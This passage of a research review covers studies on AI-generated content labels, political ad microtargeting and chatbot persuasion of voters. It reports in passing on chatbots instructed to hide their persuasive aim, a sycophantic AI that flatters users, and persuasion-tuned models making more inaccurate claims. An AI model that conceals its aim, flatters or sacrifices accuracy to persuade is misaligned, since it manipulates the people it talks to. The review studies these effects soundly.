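The 2025 paper by Wittenberg and colleagues measured what people said they would do. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), by Gamage and colleagues, reported a consistent result on engagement from another survey experiment, with 911 participants and ten label designs. In that experiment, labels made people think an image was AI-generated but did not significantly change their liking, commenting or sharing.

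Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content, and found that disclosures reduced engagement. Other changes on the platform could have affected that comparison, but they also found an effect in the same direction in eight preregistered experiments. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a similar drop in two smaller experiments, which was largest for emotional content.

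Carney and colleagues trace the drop to the relationship between creator and audience. Followers often feel a one-sided bond with a creator, and a disclosure weakens it, partly because they think the creator made less effort. Disclosures that pointed to the creator's effort did less damage. Neither doubts about quality nor a general dislike of AI explained the result. This may be why the survey experiments on fake news images found so little effect, since a respondent who sees one screenshot of a stranger's post has no such bond. If so, process-based labels will reduce honest creators' audiences but do little to stop people from sharing fakes.

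None of this shows how labels affect belief in a real feed, because platforms record likes rather than beliefs. Random assignment on a platform would at least measure behavior more cleanly. The registered plan for *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* describes such a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with four groups that see labels and one that doesn't.

### Arguments written by AI

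Labels seem to have much less effect on how people respond to written arguments than to fake photos. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who got a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their attitudes, their judgments of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

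Compared with no label, the AI label changed the persuasive effect by 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a label removing more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people hold firm views, which gave the labels a good chance of having an effect.

A label would weaken a fake photo but not an argument because a photo persuades as evidence that something happened. A real picture of an arrest exists because an arrest took place in front of a camera, but anyone can generate a picture of an arrest that never happened. A picture that people know is synthetic therefore gives them little reason to believe in the event. An argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. If a message says that colleges earn money from their athletes and should therefore pay them, readers can weigh the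 premise and the conclusion for themselves.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the messages also cited evidence and experts that readers had to take on trust. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a factual, logical style seems credible whatever its source, and that an AI label might make a message less persuasive if it were written in a more personal voice. The word "expert" in the label may also have helped. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers have little to judge it by except the source. That would explain why Altay and Gilardi found that labeling text had an effect and Gallegos and colleagues did not.

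To have an effect, a label also has to tell people something they don't know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Attitudes moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

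But more information doesn't always reduce influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI system that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. Telling people only that it was an AI changed nothing. Warning them about the flattery made them trust the system slightly less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on how far they accepted its advice. Perhaps people resist a campaign they know is trying to steer them more than a machine that agrees with them. Disclosing intent, like self-declaring AI use, also relies on the campaign to tell the truth.

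## Experiments on targeted political messages and persuasion by AI

A campaign that conceals its aim can also conceal why it sent a particular message to a particular person. Concern about this grew after the 2016 US election, when it emerged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target political ads. The firm most likely exaggerated when it boasted that it could sway people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It was still disputed whether such methods worked at all when Wittenberg and her co-authors set out to measure their effects.

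Targeting means choosing which finished message to show a person based on one or more of their characteristics, such as party or age. Microtargeting does this using a combination of several characteristics. Personalization means writing or adapting a message for one person. This used to be too expensive to do for millions of voters, but a language model can write or adapt a message in seconds.

### When targeting pays

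Suppose a campaign has two ads and an audience split equally between two groups. Ad A moves opinion by 6 points in group 1 and 2 points in group 2. Ad B moves opinion by 2 points in group 1 and 5 points in group 2. The table shows the effect of each way to distribute the ads.

| Strategy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees ad A, the best single ad | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone sees ad B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
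| Each person sees a random ad | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Each group sees the ad that suits it | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each group sees the wrong ad | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Targeting gains 1.5 points (38%) over the best single ad and 3.5 points (175%) over mismatched ads. The ads and the people are the same in both comparisons, so a study's headline figure depends heavily on what it compares targeting with.

Targeting works better than showing everyone the same ad only if different groups respond best to different ads. If ad B moved group 2 by only 1 point, the groups would still respond very differently, but ad A would work better for both, so the campaign should show it to everyone. The campaign must also predict who belongs to which group. In the original example, a correct guess yields 5.5 points on average and a wrong one yields 2, so a campaign that guesses right less than 57% of the time would do better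 with ad A alone.

Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had analyzed 59 experiments on political ads and found small effects regardless of the message or audience. This gave reason to doubt that political audiences differ enough for targeting to help much.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested targeting in two stages, using online surveys of Americans in 2022. In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about a policy. The ads concerned either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill backed by President Biden, or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to estimate from the answers which ad would work best on which kind of person.

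The second stage applied those estimates in a test with more than 5,000 people. A comparison group again received basic information. The others saw the best-performing ad from the first stage, an ad chosen at random, or an ad that the model picked based on one to four of their personal characteristics. An ad can rank first partly by luck, and picking the best ad for each of many small groups creates many chances for this error. Testing the choices on new answers keeps lucky first-stage results from inflating the ads' measured effects.

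MIT News reported that targeting ads by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. That is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If the best single ad moved opinion by 2 points, for example, the targeted ads would move it by 3.4. The figure also covers two policies, and the advantage appeared mainly on immigration, where targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The firm adds that the immigration ads argued for the bill, while the basic-income ads argued against the policy. With only two policies, and ads that differed in both subject and direction, it is hard to know why targeting helped much more on immigration.

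Using more characteristics added nothing. One likely reason is that each extra characteristic divides the same data into smaller groups. If 500 people watched an ad in the first stage, splitting them by party leaves about 250 in each of two groups, but splitting them by four characteristics with two values each leaves about 31 in each of 16. An average over 31 people is nearly three times as noisy as one over 250, so the model would often pick the wrong ad. One characteristic may also have already captured most of the real differences. The result is evidence against the idea that a campaign needs a huge personal file on every voter, since one that knows only party registration may get most of the benefit.

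In a second experiment, the campaign also had to choose which issue to raise with each person, such as healthcare with one and the minimum wage with another. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that targeting beat showing everyone a single pretested ad, though it clearly beat sending out untested ads. Much of targeting's apparent advantage may therefore come from testing, which a campaign can do without knowing anything about individual voters.

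*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 51 US campaigns' own records of 146 experiments, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The ads differed somewhat in how well they worked, and common theories of persuasion poorly predicted which would work best. Testing ads is therefore worth the money, mostly for campaigns that can afford to show the winning ad widely.

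Two other studies of targeting gave similarly mixed results. Harukawa (2021) showed people one of five real ads attacking Biden during the 2020 campaign, then used their responses to choose ads for a second group. Targeting had no significant average effect on partisans, but it raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points among people who favored neither party and had not yet voted. That effect is large, but a subgroup result is more likely to be due to chance than a result from the whole sample. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a British test of climate messages in which the message with the broadest appeal did better than messages a model chose for each individual. Researchers used one survey both to find the broad message and to train the model, which then chose messages for people in a separate sample.

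Targeting would probably gain less outside a survey, because a campaign also has to get the right ad to the right person. Rand told MIT News that a campaign rarely learns whether an ad changed a vote, whereas a company selling widgets learns at once whether an ad led to a sale. He thought campaigns that don't target may be wasting persuasive power, but added that targeting is "clearly not mind control". Wittenberg said it was important to learn "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when".

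### Messages written for one person

The main weakness of targeting is that the campaign must already have an ad that suits each group. A language model could in principle avoid this. The early experiments on this made different comparisons, so their results seem to contradict each other.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether ads are more persuasive when they match a person's openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty. British participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten ads from 1 to 5 and then answered questions about their own openness. The team measured mismatch as the absolute difference between the person's openness score and the ad's, each expressed in standard deviations from its average. For real Facebook ads, each additional unit of mismatch lowered the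 rating by 0.07 or 0.08. When OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrote ads to suit people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.01 and could have been chance. With the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, it was 0.03 and statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues calculated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would "persuade" another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They counted a person as persuaded if that person's rating of the ad passed the middle of the scale, but someone can find an ad persuasive without changing an opinion. They cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measured attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are useful but far from equivalent to those measures.

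*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured actual changes in opinion in a larger test, with GPT-4 and 8,587 participants. Some participants received messages that the model wrote live, using up to nine of their characteristics. Others received a generic message written without personal data, or one personalized to the wrong characteristics. The table shows how far each type of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

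| Issue | Correct data | Generic message | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message was slightly more persuasive than the personalized one, though the difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.226). The 95% interval calculated from that *P* value puts personalization's effect relative to the generic message between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.9, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Each extra characteristic in the data was associated with 0.13 points of additional persuasion, or only about one point between one characteristic and nine, and this association could also be due to chance.

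The comparison between the first and last columns is closest to the one Simchon and colleagues made. Messages based on correct data did better than those based on wrong data by 1.7 points, or 55%, but this difference was also not statistically significant. The positive result for personality and the null result for demographic data are compatible, because a personalized message can beat a badly matched one and still be no better than a good generic one, as in the invented example where the wrong ads performed worst.

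Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. Or GPT-4 may have had a crude idea of what, say, older Republican women believe, and written messages that struck such readers as stereotyped. The results on China fit the second explanation, because the personalized messages on that issue did significantly worse than the generic one. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding that AI cannot improve personalization, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and expected personalization to show an advantage with better models or methods.

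In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4, but gave it the harder task of arguing against people's existing views on immigration or school education. They compared one generic message, a personalized message and two kinds of conversation. One kind of conversation was motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change. Every approach moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, except motivational interviewing on immigration, which had no significant effect. Neither personalization nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

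### Conversations with chatbots

Larger studies have since found that conversation does help, and they better estimate how much personal data contributes. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and a few other details. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with those details than against a person without them, though the interval was wide, from 26% to 161%.

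That 81% combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Without personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds by roughly 20%, which could have been chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second (1.81 by 1.20) suggests that the details raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will also overestimate these differences. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were equally good.

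A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt, Margetts, Rand and others found that personal data mattered less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* was published in *Science* in December 2025. According to the summary shared by Tappin (2025), it covered 76,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalization increased persuasion by less than one percentage point, while additional training for persuasiveness increased it by as much as 51% and instructions on how to argue by as much as 27%. Conversations were about 40% more persuasive than a fixed message.

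The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims. Training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This problem differs from the one Cambridge Analytica raised, because a campaign doesn't need private data to make a chatbot more persuasive if it can have the chatbot produce more claims than a voter has time to check.

That study covered policy issues, on which many people have no firm opinion. Hause Lin, Berinsky, Rand and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections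 in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was around 10 points.

Lin and colleagues note that 3.9 points is about four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier US elections. The ads were tested in separate studies, and people who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes give it far more attention than most ads receive. Still, the chatbots changed people's views of presidential candidates, which are usually hard to change. Facts again seemed to matter, since a chatbot told not to use them was much less persuasive. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

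*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examines how ten strategies that newer models used in conversation relate to changes in people's opinions. Tailoring messages was associated with slightly more persuasion (an estimate of 0.08), as was asking questions to elicit personal details (0.09). Calls to action were much more strongly associated with persuasion (0.38), while an argumentative style was associated with less persuasion (−0.33). Using named sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with persuasion (0.01).

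The models chose these strategies during the conversation, so the estimates don't isolate causal effects as a randomized survey experiment would. A chatbot may urge people to act because they have already been persuaded, and argue harder with people who resist. The near-zero estimate for evidence is also weak grounds for rejecting the *Science* result. If most conversations contain some evidence, there are few without it to compare them with, and the amount of evidence could still matter.

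### Warnings about targeting

People hardly notice when a message is tailored to them. In the GPT-4 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, readers of a correctly personalized message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to think it would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. Readers could learn from a warning that a message was personalized.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether pop-up warnings reduce the persuasiveness of political ads matched to people's personalities. Across three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated the matched ads as more persuasive than the others, and the warnings made no meaningful difference. This resembles the finding that an "AI-generated" label doesn't make a written argument less persuasive.

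But the studies measured how persuasive the ads seemed, and a reader could rate an ad just as highly while resolving not to be swayed by it. The pop-ups also mainly told people why they were seeing an ad. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot instructions that halved attitude change instead revealed the chatbot's aim. Another possibility is to teach people about their own personality, and Simchon and colleagues cite evidence that this makes them better at detecting microtargeted ads.

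### Ads in real campaigns

Field experiments avoid the artificial attention that surveys create, but they usually measure turnout rather than vote choice because ballots are secret. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million program of social media ads for Biden and against Trump, aimed at 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states in 2020. A randomly chosen part of that audience saw the ads over eight months. Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model classed as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those it classed as leaning toward Trump.

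The fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Targeting relies on differences like this one, since groups can respond in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. The gain among Biden leaners was still small, at four additional voters per thousand.

In another experiment, with nearly 63,000 participants, researchers working with Meta removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the same election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, views of the candidates or turnout. This is good evidence that the ads, as campaigns used them, had little effect on those users during those weeks. It is weaker evidence about targeting, because no group saw the same number of untargeted ads instead. Most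 presidential ads also went to the party's own supporters, and many asked for money, so there were few chances to observe an ad winning over an opponent.

Ads meant to keep people from voting may work differently. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* describes a study of more than 10,000 Americans who installed an app that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. People who saw Facebook ads discouraging voting were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not. The study, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, did not assign the ads at random. The advertisers chose the audience, perhaps picking people already wavering about whether to vote, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. A randomized test would avoid this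 problem, but researchers would have to discourage people from voting.
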